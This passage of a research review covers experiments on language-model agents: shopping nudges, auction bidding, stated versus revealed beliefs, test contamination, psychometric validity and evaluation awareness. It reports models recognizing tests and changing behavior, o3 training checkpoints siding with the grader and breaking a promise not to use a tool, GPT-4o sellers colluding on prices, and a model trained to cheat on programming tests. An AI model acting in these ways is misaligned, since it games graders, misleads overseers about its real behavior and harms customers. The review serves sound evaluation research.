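| People | 5.0 (n.s.) | 9.4 (n.s.) | – | 9.9 | – |

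(n.s. = not statistically significant)

Most agents seem to consider one feature at a time. They choose by rating if the ratings differ, then by price, and a nudge has the most influence when the products match on both. Once the program made the prices equal, the originally cheaper product had no significant advantage, so the agents were responding to the price itself rather than to something that goes with it, such as a plainer description.

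Order effects were large and went in both directions. GPT-4.1 Nano was about 90 percentage points more likely to buy a product if it viewed that product first. It may often have bought before opening the second tab, which could be checked in its action log. When ratings were equal, most models favored the second product, possibly because its page was already open and buying it took fewer steps. Neither explanation would apply to a vignette that shows both options at once.

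Cherep and colleagues also added a sentence about the user to the instructions for six models. When they wrote that the user "doesn't trust recommendations from experts", an expert's endorsement had almost no effect. When they wrote that the user highly values such recommendations, the agents nearly always bought the endorsed product and mostly ignored price and rating. Such instructions have a large but imprecise effect, since a user who values expert opinion probably still cares about price.

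### When following a cue is a mistake

Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are strongly biased choosers, partly because the 30 people they tested reacted much less to the same cues. But a large effect can also result from choosing well. Suppose two products differ only in their ratings, and the higher-rated one is better 55% of the time. An agent that always buys the higher-rated product gets the better one 55% of the time, which is the best it can do. Having the higher rating then raises a product's chance of being bought from 0 to 100%. A person who buys the higher-rated product only 55% of the time shows an effect of 10 points (from 45% to 55%), but gets the better product only 50.5% of the time (0.55² + 0.45²).

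The nudges raise a similar problem. The researchers assigned "best seller" at random, so it carried no information about quality, but the agent had no evidence of that. On a site with accurate labels, the claim would be weak evidence in the product's favor. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free", another of the ten sentences, is a real saving. The results show that a seller who can edit a page can influence what agents buy, but to show that the agent is making a mistake, a researcher needs a case where following the cue can't serve the user.

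In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed agents a screenshot of a mock shop with eight products in two rows. In some tests, the listings were identical except that one was slightly cheaper or had a slightly higher rating, which made it the single best choice. When one product was 1% cheaper, GPT-4o failed to choose it more than 25% of the time. When one product's rating was 0.1 stars higher, GPT-4o failed to choose it in 71.7% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4 in 28.7%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose it. An agent choosing at random would fail 87.5% of the time. Missing a 1% discount costs the user little, and failures were much rarer when the discount was 10%.

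Allouah and colleagues varied prices, ratings, badges and positions at random among real products and fitted a random-utility model to the agents' choices. Position had a large effect. Claude Sonnet 4 would choose a product in the bottom right corner 4.5% of the time, but would choose the same product about five times as often if it were near the middle of the top row. GPT-4.1 preferred the first column, and Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the last two.

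Since the fitted utility depends on the logarithm of price, a cue with coefficient β offsets a price increase of

exp(β/|β_price|) − 1

For Claude, the coefficient is 1.060 for the shop's "Overall Pick" badge and −1.623 for price, so the badge offsets a 92% higher price. By the same calculation, moving a product to the top row offsets roughly a doubling of its price.

Telling the agents to ignore a product's position did not substantially reduce its effect on their choices, so at least part of the effect is a failure to do what the user asked, even though a high position in a shop could be a sensible cue, as in search results. The effect also persisted when the agents received a plain list of product data instead of a screenshot. After an update, Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the top row instead of the bottom one, so an audit of one version may not apply to the next.

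Framing tests change how a choice is presented while keeping the facts the same. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) asked models to recommend one of two equivalent products after adding a sentence, the cue, to one of them. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The price increase measures the cue's strength even when the model always follows the cue at equal prices.

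For headphones, GPT-4o would accept a 22.3% premium for "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" over "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". The two sentences state the same fact, so the user would pay $29 more on a $130 pair for no benefit. At equal prices, the "9 out of 10" wording won 72% of choices and "Only a few left in stock" won 95%, but the stock message was worth a premium of only 1.6%. A researcher who looked only at choice rates would have judged the stock message the stronger cue.

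GPT-4o also gave more weight to relevant endorsements. "Recommended by audio experts" was worth a 19.8% price premium on headphones but only 1.9% on a coffee machine. An endorsement from suitable experts was worth 21.6% on the coffee machine. Whether 20% is too much depends on how reliable the experts are and what the user wants. A premium also reflects how sensitive a model is to price. Amazon's Nova Micro accepted more than double the price for some cues, but it also chose the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time when their prices differed by 10%.

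Buecheler and colleagues presented each choice in a single short prompt, which made it practical to run 113,472 trials. These premiums therefore measure how an agent responds to a cue sentence it has certainly received, but an agent browsing a real shop may never scroll to it.

### Defaults, labels and more reasoning

Giving an agent more time to reason might protect it from nudges. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* with 3,600 agents based on six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each agent operated a simulated grocery shop and chose one of two products in each of six categories. In one condition, the shop preselected one product as the default. In another, a label claimed that one product had the highest customer satisfaction in its category.

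In *Nudging Decision Models* (Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues, 2026), high reasoning lowered the share of agents that kept the default from 92% to 86%, but raised the share that followed the label from 96% to 98%. Halimeh and colleagues conclude that reasoning only changes which nudges work on agents and does not make them more robust.

An agent that relies less on defaults and more on claims about customer satisfaction may simply be using information better, because a default reveals little about quality, while a satisfaction claim is relevant if true. To test this, a researcher could make the claim demonstrably false, or put it on a worse product, and see whether more reasoning still increases its effect.

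Kaltenpoth and colleagues tested three decision models, a new type of model that picks from listed options without writing text, in the same shop. The models kept the default in 97.5–99.9% of choices and followed the label in 75–96%. In the control condition, they chose the target product 47–49% of the time. A model that always chose the same product would also score 50%, because each product was the target in half the runs. Without the control results for each product, it is unclear whether the default overrode a preference or only decided the choice when the model had none.

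### Auctions and school places with a known best move

Some auctions have a provably best strategy, whereas the best choice in a shop usually depends on what the user wants. In a second-price auction, each bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you. Suppose it is worth $30 and you bid $25. If the highest rival bid is $20, you win and pay $20, just as you would with a bid of $30. If the highest rival bid is $27, you lose an item you could have bought at a $3 profit. Bidding below $30 therefore never helps, and bidding above it can only make you win at a loss.

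In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) gave this auction to four older models, chosen because they understood the task but still made mistakes. Three bidders each received a random value for the item, from $0 to $49. In a second version, the price rose step by step and each bidder only had to decide whether to stay in. If everyone plays well, both versions give the item to the same bidder at the same price, apart from rounding.

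| Model | Average bid minus value, sealed bids | Average bid minus value, rising price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

All four models bid too low on average, whereas people tend to bid too high. Two findings suggest that the low bids were mistakes rather than attempts to help rivals by reducing what the winner pays. A bidder who cared about its rivals should also drop out early when the price rises in steps, but in that format the gap mostly disappeared for GPT-4o and Gemma. The models' most common written plan was also to bid just below the item's value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only if winners pay their own bid.

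Zhu and colleagues also had models rank four schools in a matching system where an honest ranking is always best. On average, the models put 4.2% of school pairs in the wrong order. Briefly explaining that a rejection only passes the application on to the next choice reduced this to 0.2%. Prompting the models to plan through the rounds or think about the other participants made their play worse overall.

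Choices made in sequence are harder to score. In another version of the matching task, the system asked students about one school at a time. The reconstructed rankings contained no errors, even though Claude gave a wrong answer in 16 of 194 decisions. If the system places a student after one question, there is no pair of schools to compare, so a score designed for full rankings misses a wrong answer.

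### What a model says and what it does

When an auction plan named an amount, the bid almost always matched it, but better bids did not come with better explanations. Telling the models that a bid determines whether they win, but not what they pay, reduced the average error from $3.20 to $1.95, yet none of the 600 plans repeated this reason. Asking for the worst case of each bid raised the share of plans that mentioned worst cases from 2% to 43% but barely changed the average error. A developer who judged the two prompts by the explanations would therefore have chosen the one that improved bidding less.

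Models' stated values also do not reliably predict their choices. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares the general principles that models state with their decisions in concrete scenarios. The size of the gap depends on which answers are allowed. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), the ranking of models' stated values came much closer to their forced choices in scenarios when the models could give a neutral answer about their principles. When the scenarios also allowed neutral answers, many models kept choosing them, and the correlation fell to around zero or below.

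Wang and colleagues object that choices in imagined scenarios are not really revealed preferences, because the model doesn't have to do anything afterward. In their own experiments, models had to do the tasks they chose. For example, a model could choose between sorting a list of words and sorting one twice as long, or between writing a certain number of metaphors and writing twice as many. Comparing choices on the sorting and metaphor tasks separates a dislike of tedious work from a general preference for short answers.

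The estimated effect of a question having an unwelcome honest answer is −310 points on a scale like the one used for chess ratings, which means a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. A sycophancy test that asks the question directly would miss this, since the model might answer honestly if it had no alternative. A researcher could test whether having to do the task matters by offering the same pairs as purely hypothetical choices.

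A model's stated probabilities may also fail to explain its decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, gave models medical cases and asked for the probability of a condition in one conversation and a decision in another. The model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. The test does not assume any particular view of how bad a missed diagnosis is. It requires two things:

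1. Once the stated probability is known, the decision contains no further information about whether the patient is ill.
2. As the stated probability rises, decisions shift toward actions that are better for ill patients.

Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of being ill and diagnoses half of them. If 20 of the 50 diagnosed patients are ill but only 10 of the other 50 are, the first condition fails, because the model's decisions reflect information that its stated probabilities left out.

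Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks. The first condition failed in all 16 combinations of model and task, but the failures were mostly small. Adding the model's decision to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting illness by 15% on average for Llama and by 5–6% for the others. The second condition clearly held in nine combinations and clearly failed in one, Llama on childhood fever. They prove that if both conditions hold, the data are consistent with a nearly rational decision maker who believes the stated probabilities. A model that deliberately misreported its beliefs could still meet both conditions.

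Failing the first condition doesn't prove that a model has separate beliefs for speaking and acting. If it rounds both 26% and 34% to 30% when it answers, but decides using the exact figures, its decisions will contain extra information. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, allow for this by treating every answer as a noisy sign of one hidden belief *z*. For a yes-or-no decision, they assume

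log-odds of "yes" = *a* + *b* × log[*z*/(1 − *z*)]

The researchers gave each model 16 prompts on each of 500 cases, in three areas that included kidney disease screening and the social deduction game Werewolf. They estimated *z* from the answers to the probability questions and used it to predict the decisions, then estimated it from the decisions and used it to predict the probability answers. For the most capable models, the predictions put 80–95% of pairs of cases in the right order.

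Some prompts described the same decision in different ways. For example, acting whenever the probability exceeds one third is equivalent to treating a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm. Capable models mostly treated such descriptions alike, while weaker models were less consistent. The evidence covers written decisions about yes-or-no questions, not long sequences of actions.

Separating beliefs from preferences helps in correcting an agent. A medical agent that fails to order a test may think the disease is unlikely, or may give too little weight to the harm of missing it. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) combines a model's stated beliefs with an estimated utility function to calculate how much of the harm comes from its beliefs and how much from its preferences.

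### Realism, control and tests before deployment

Letting an agent act makes an experiment more realistic but harder to analyze. A nudge can change which pages the agent opens, which affects everything it sees afterward. If a "best seller" label leads some agents to buy without opening the other tab, a researcher who analyzes only runs in which the agent opened both tabs will be comparing different kinds of run across conditions. The safe comparison includes every run, grouped by assigned condition. Researchers also need to count failed runs, like refusals, for each condition. Kaltenpoth and colleagues stopped any run that exceeded 60 actions and restarted it up to a set number of times.

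The shopping studies also keep the task simple. ABxLab offers two products at a time, and the shop that Allouah and colleagues built has no product pages. These limits make it easier to identify what caused a choice, but the effects may be larger or smaller in a shop with thousands of products, customer reviews and a search box.

Chen, Hansen and Lu, in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, propose using economic experiments to test agents before deployment. An evaluator would have a model play games about trust, bargaining and pricing, estimate its preferences, and check whether they predict its behavior in situations not used for the estimate. A certificate would cover a specific model version, system prompt, set of tools and area of use, and would expire if any of these changed. Companies that passed could receive some legal protection if the system later caused harm.

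In a trial with GPT-4o, the researchers estimated how much it dislikes receiving more than another player. In a standard utility function, a player who is ahead gets

*U* = own payoff − *g* × (own payoff − other's payoff)

The estimate of *g*, the amount subtracted for each dollar a player receives beyond what the other player gets, was 0.67 for GPT-4o and 0.24 for people. A split that gives the player $10 and the other player $4 is therefore worth 10 − 0.67 × 6 = 5.98 with GPT-4o's value and 10 − 0.24 × 6 = 8.56 with the human value. An equal split of $7 each is worth 7 in both cases, so GPT-4o would choose the equal split and a person would choose the unequal one.

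A preference that looks generous in a two-player game can harm people outside the game. When two GPT-4o sellers repeatedly set prices under an instruction not to undermine profits, their prices gradually rose to the level a monopolist would charge, and sometimes above it. The sellers were cooperating at their customers' expense, and an evaluator who tested only bargaining and trust might have approved them.

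Chen and colleagues also trained versions of GPT-4o on choices calculated from a specified utility function. A version trained to ask what would happen if everyone acted the same way resisted stable collusion on prices. Its score for resisting attempts to bypass its safety rules rose from 0.22 to 0.84, but it made up facts just as often. These results show that training on a few games can change behavior elsewhere, but certification needs evidence that preferences measured in an unmodified model predict what it will do in a real market.

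A company could also train a model to recognize the standard games and play them fairly, which is part of the wider problem of agents noticing that they are being tested. To counter this, Chen and colleagues suggest drawing new payoffs and descriptions for each test. They also expect that a model that only appears fair would make the same choice whatever the payoffs. But that pattern alone would not prove cheating, because GPT-4o was already strikingly insensitive to payoffs without extra training.

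## What can go wrong between a test result and a claim about the system

A test records how a model answered certain prompts. Claims about the model usually go further, such as the claim that it understands other people's beliefs or would treat real customers the same way. Such a claim can be wrong even if the researcher has accounted for wording, order and random variation.

### Items the model has seen before

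Contamination means that a test, or discussion of its answer, is in the model's training data. It was central to an early dispute about theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe. In 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 did about as well as nine-year-old children on classic tests of this ability. In one item, a bag full of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam reads the label but can't see inside. GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability to the correct answer, that Sam believes the bag contains chocolate.

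In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) changed details that should reverse the answer. GPT-3.5 still gave chocolate a probability of 95% when the bag was transparent, 98% when Sam couldn't read, and 87% when Sam had filled the bag and written the label herself. Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average. For example, if a program answers 100 easy multiplication questions correctly but fails on 213 × 261, it has probably memorized answers without learning to multiply.

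However, failing an altered item does not prove that the model memorized the original. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) found in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* that models often fail because they don't infer that someone who sees a transparent container knows what is in it. To distinguish memorization from this missing inference, a researcher can also write new stories with the original logic, such as one about a sealed tin of buttons labeled "nails". If a model passes these but fails the transparent versions, it has a gap in its reasoning, and memory of the famous story can't explain its successes.

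Bose made a similar comparison in 2026 with Solomon Asch's conformity experiment. Asch asked people which of three lines matched a reference line, after several actors had given the same wrong answer. About a third of participants went along with the group. In the model version, five scripted participants gave the wrong answer, and the prompt named the experiment and told the model that it valued group harmony. Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46% of trials with lines but in only 4% of trials with invented strings of symbols. It probably conformed on the lines because it had learned about the famous experiment, and had no general tendency to conform. The larger gpt-oss-120B conformed in 97% of trials with lines and 86% with symbols, so its behavior depended much less on the familiar material.

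New items can change more than how familiar the test is to the model. Bose also tested anchoring, with an index that is 0 if the model ignores the anchor and 1 if it repeats it. gpt-oss-120B scored 0 on general-knowledge questions and about 0.95 on questions about invented goods. The anchor was the only information the model had about the invented goods, so following it may have been reasonable.

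A model may also have learned what result an experiment is supposed to produce without memorizing its wording. When Bose's prompts named the framing experiment, the framing effect was 62 percentage points on the textbook story and 79 on a new one. Although each figure comes from a single story, memory of the textbook numbers can't explain a larger effect on new material, and the model may have learned that such experiments are supposed to produce a difference. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) makes a similar distinction for knowledge tests, where paraphrasing counters word-for-word memory but countering other kinds of memorization requires new material.

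Comparing a treatment with a control on the same item offers some protection against memorization. *AMEL* (2026) points out that if a model has memorized an answer, the memory affects both versions and cancels out when the researcher subtracts one result from the other. But if the experiment is famous, the model may have memorized the difference between treatment and control.

Researchers can also ask a model whether it recognizes a text, but this needs a control too. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) asked GPT-6 Luna which of four versions of a text came from a published dataset. The model favored the original for 47.2% of items, compared with the 25% expected by chance. It did exactly as well on control items, so it was responding to features of the writing, not memory.

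Personality questionnaires need the same caution. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models on four popular questionnaires. GPT-5 filled in the missing keyword in 79% of items, compared with an average of 39% across models. When told to aim for a particular score on an item, GPT-5 missed by only 0.1 points on average, so it could fake a profile. But a model that understands an item could do this without having seen it before. When the models tried to write out items from the questionnaire's name and the item's number, the results had an average similarity of 0.31 to the real text. A short definition of the trait scored 0.32, so many models may have known little more than the topic.

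The best remedy is to write new items, keep them private and run them alongside the famous ones. The two sets should be equally difficult, which researchers can check by testing people who don't know the originals.

### Whether the test measures what its name says

A test has construct validity if it measures the property it is named after. Psychologists can spend years establishing this for a questionnaire, but their evidence is about people. In *Is Machine Psychology here?*, Löhn, Kiehne and colleagues (2024) proposed seven requirements for using human tests on language models and reviewed 25 studies against them. They found that the studies lacked suitable checks of reliability and construct validity, that many were not reproducible, and that the size of the effect of contamination and other irrelevant influences on the results was unknown.

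Reliability means that a test gives similar results when repeated, or that its items agree with one another. Reliability doesn't guarantee validity, since a bathroom scale that always shows five kilograms too much is still reliable. Factor structure is the pattern of which items' answers rise and fall together. People who say they worry a lot also tend to say they get upset easily, so psychologists group these items into one factor, neuroticism.

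In a model, items can rise and fall together for another reason. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a 300-item personality questionnaire and 24 measures of risk-taking. The personality questionnaire mixes forward items, such as "I worry about things", with reverse items, such as "I keep my cool". If *F* and *R* are a respondent's average answers to the two kinds and *m* is the middle of the scale, then

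trait = *m* + (*F* − *R*)/2 and response bias = (*F* + *R*)/2 − *m*

On a scale from 1 to 5, a worrier might answer 4 to the forward items and 2 to the reverse ones, which gives a neuroticism score of 4 and a bias of 0. A model that answers 4 to everything has a neuroticism score of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of 1. A questionnaire with only forward items would give both a neuroticism score of 4.

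Among about 21,000 people, those with higher average scores on forward-keyed items had lower average scores on reverse-keyed items, with correlations from −0.69 to −0.82 across five personality traits. Among the models, the correlations were positive, from 0.61 to 0.81. Response bias accounts for a share (1 + ρ)/2 of the variation between respondents, where ρ is the correlation. For neuroticism, this share is 84% in models and 9% in people.

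This share would also be high if models had small biases but hardly differed in personality. In most models, however, the bias was large. On the index that Meyer and colleagues use, it averaged 0.48 for open models and 0.23 for commercial ones, compared with 0.09 for the average person.

Response bias can also make a bad test look reliable. Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of how well items agree, was 0.85 to 0.96 for models on questionnaires with few or no reverse items. On balanced tests, including choices between gambles, agreement between items fell to about zero. A high alpha may therefore show only that a model tends to choose the same end of the scale. Using equal numbers of forward and reverse items exposes this problem, as does switching which option is risky across a set of gambles.

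Comparing a model with people also requires measurement invariance, which means that respondents with the same level of a trait give the same answers on average, whichever group they belong to. For one item, psychologists write

answer = τ + λθ + noise

where θ is the trait, λ is how strongly the answer depends on it and τ is the starting level. Suppose λ is 0.6 for both people and models, but τ is 1 for people and 2 for models. At a trait level of 3, people average 2.8 and models 3.8. A researcher would see a difference of a full point between two groups with the same trait.

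The weakest form of invariance requires the same items to group together. Stricter forms also require equal loadings (λ), and then equal intercepts (τ), across groups. Lin advises against comparing average scores until there is evidence for the strict form, and notes that questionnaires written for humans often fail even the weakest form when given to models. The original factors break up, and the items regroup by whether agreeing raises or lowers the score. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found that the models differed mainly along one dimension, which suggests that questionnaires with different names partly measure the same thing.

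Strict invariance may be too demanding a requirement. *GYROval* describes a dispute over a well-known index of social values that fails this test across human cultures. The index's creator, the political scientist Christian Welzel, rejects the requirement. A researcher who doesn't require strict invariance still needs other evidence that the scores are comparable, such as a finding that they predict the same behavior in both groups.

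### Self-descriptions and behavior

Personality scores mostly fail to predict what models do. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models personality questionnaires and tasks on risk-taking, social bias, honesty and giving in to a user's opinion. Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction found in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable greatly raised its agreeableness score but had no significant effect on how often it gave in to the user. Only Qwen3 235B did clearly better than chance, with 82% of its links in the human direction.

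Human traits may be the wrong ones to ask a model about. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) therefore wrote 300 items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers formed five factors with alphas of at least 0.93. Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary user requests. Three models rated all of them, and 151 people rated a subset.

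The models' self-descriptions had an average correlation of 0.09 with the human ratings, far below the 0.55 to 0.78 that even a perfect self-description could have reached given the noise in those ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as much less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded. Self-reported wordiness had the highest correlation, 0.40, but with only 25 models the interval included zero.

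Using models as judges could have hidden the problem. On a factor for how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the model judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's. The difference was statistically significant, though the test was not corrected for the other comparisons. Before claiming that a model is cautious, a researcher should therefore have people rate its behavior in the relevant setting, or at least a sample of it large enough to check the automated ratings.

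### Tests that the model recognizes

People often make themselves look better on questionnaires, which psychologists call social desirability bias. Salecha and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models do the same. The researchers varied how many personality questions a model saw at once, since a longer list makes it more obvious that the prompt is a personality test. According to the summary in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, models including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 moved toward socially desirable answers when they inferred they were being evaluated, and the effect was larger in newer models.

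Balancing forward and reverse items doesn't remove this bias. A model biased toward appearing calm can answer 1 to "I worry about things" and 5 to "I keep my cool". The formulas above then give a neuroticism score of 1 and a response bias of 0, the same as for a respondent who really is calm.

More recent studies test directly whether models can recognize a test. Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "test" rating than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents.

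*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated this with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model in each commercial family scored highest. The paper also identified two weaknesses in earlier methods. First, asking every model the same questions could lower a score by up to 0.08, because different questions worked best for different models. Second, every judge considered Claude's writing more typical of real use, so a judge could score well by recognizing Claude's style if most of the real transcripts came from Claude and most of the test transcripts came from other models.

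These scores measure what a model can detect when asked. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), 11 of 15 models treated the task as a test in less than 5% of their written reasoning in every condition. The models may have recognized tests more often than that, because a model can recognize a test without writing that it has.

A model can also recognize a test without changing its behavior. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognizing a test, mentioning it and acting on it. It cites experiments in which changing a model's internal representation of being tested changed how often the model complied with harmful requests. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models'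 behavior hardly differed when they mentioned being tested. The same paper reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess one model's alignment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

Naming an experiment in the prompt can greatly change a model's behavior. In Bose's conformity test with lines, when the prompt gave no instruction about group harmony, gpt-oss-120B never conformed if the task was called a routine group exercise, but it conformed in 83% of trials if the task was called a replication of Asch's experiment. In some of those trials, it stated the correct answer before overriding it. Neither Llama model reacted this way. The name may have worked as an instruction to behave like Asch's participants, so this result doesn't show that gpt-oss-120B would react to a test it had to recognize for itself.

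The most direct remedy is to make tests resemble real use, for example by starting from real user requests. Researchers can also check how much recognizing a test affects the results by changing only the cues that give it away. In a hiring audit, they could run the same résumés once with "Company X" and round numbers and once with realistic details. If the racial gap is the same in both versions, those cues probably don't explain it. Li and colleagues recommend reporting a test's results along with how easily models recognize it as a test.

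### The same behavior from different causes

During reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, an automated grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers intend or to do whatever it expects the grader to reward. As long as the grader rewards the intended behavior, no test of that behavior can distinguish between the two.

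In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents describe a grader that prefers one way of writing a loop in code and users who prefer another. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The documents describe only what each party wants, not how AI systems behave, so the model can't copy a described behavior.

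Both copies then do the same programming tasks. If *R* is the share of answers that use the first style, the result is

gap = *R*(grader prefers it, users don't) − *R*(users prefer it, grader doesn't)

Suppose the copies use the first style in 80% and 30% of their answers. The gap is +50 percentage points, so the model sides with the grader. A model that sided with users would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap of zero. (The main analysis uses the difference in log-odds instead.)

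The grader's and users' preferences have to conflict because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that users like it too, as Højmark and colleagues saw in early trials. They also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might then recognize a test. In one attempt that did state them, GPT-5.5 reasoned that the prompt was testing whether it would follow the grader, and wrote the code the way users preferred.

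To check the method, they trained three versions of gpt-oss-120B, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users appeared to side slightly with the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, and the version's results were still closer to users than the original model's. They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120B that others had trained to cheat on programming tests. Its average gap in favor of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original.

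They then applied the method to four intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3, which were saved during reinforcement learning and had no safety training. The gap in favor of the grader grew during training, while gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. In another experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish the task.

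| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

An ordinary honesty test would give one rate of broken promises for each version. This design shows that the late version's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. Højmark and colleagues examined two other explanations, that a late version might absorb the documents better or reason for longer, and found them insufficient.

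Because the documents change both parties' preferences at once, the gap shows which party has more influence but not how much each has alone. The design also can't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to avoid being changed. The results apply to unfinished versions of o3 on the tasks tested, not to the released model. Still, the method could help with other tests that models tend to recognize, because the crucial information never appears in the prompt.

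### From one result to a general claim

A result from one model version may also not hold for another. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* gave three OpenAI models the same personality questionnaire 20 times each. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 3.78 for extraversion and GPT-5 averaged 3.10, while a large human sample averaged 3.18. Taken at face value, these scores would mean that GPT-3.5 Turbo is more extraverted than people and GPT-5 slightly less. Even the same service may change over time, and *Personality testing of large language models* reported limited stability when researchers repeated the tests later.

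The meaning of a score also depends on the comparison group. GPT-5 averaged 4.69 for conscientiousness, about one and a half standard deviations above the human average of 3.55. Job applicants have a reason to appear conscientious, so the difference between GPT-5 and them might be much smaller. The language of the test can matter too, and *AIPsychoBench* (2025) provides its questionnaires in eight languages so that researchers can check whether a model's profile changes between them.

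The table lists some common claims and the evidence each needs.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| This model shows a human-like bias | New items of matched difficulty, with a control for each |
| This model is more agreeable than people | Balanced items, evidence that scores are comparable, and a named human group |
| This model is cautious | Ratings of its behavior in the relevant setting, not its self-description |
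| This model will behave the same way in use | Realistic tests, and a check that cues of testing don't change the result |
| This model behaves well because it follows its developers' intentions | An experiment that sets those intentions against another possible cause |
| Language models in general have this tendency | Several model families, versions and languages |

Outside researchers can collect most of this evidence by prompting a model. Changing a model's beliefs through training requires more access, and for the unfinished versions of o3 it required OpenAI's cooperation.
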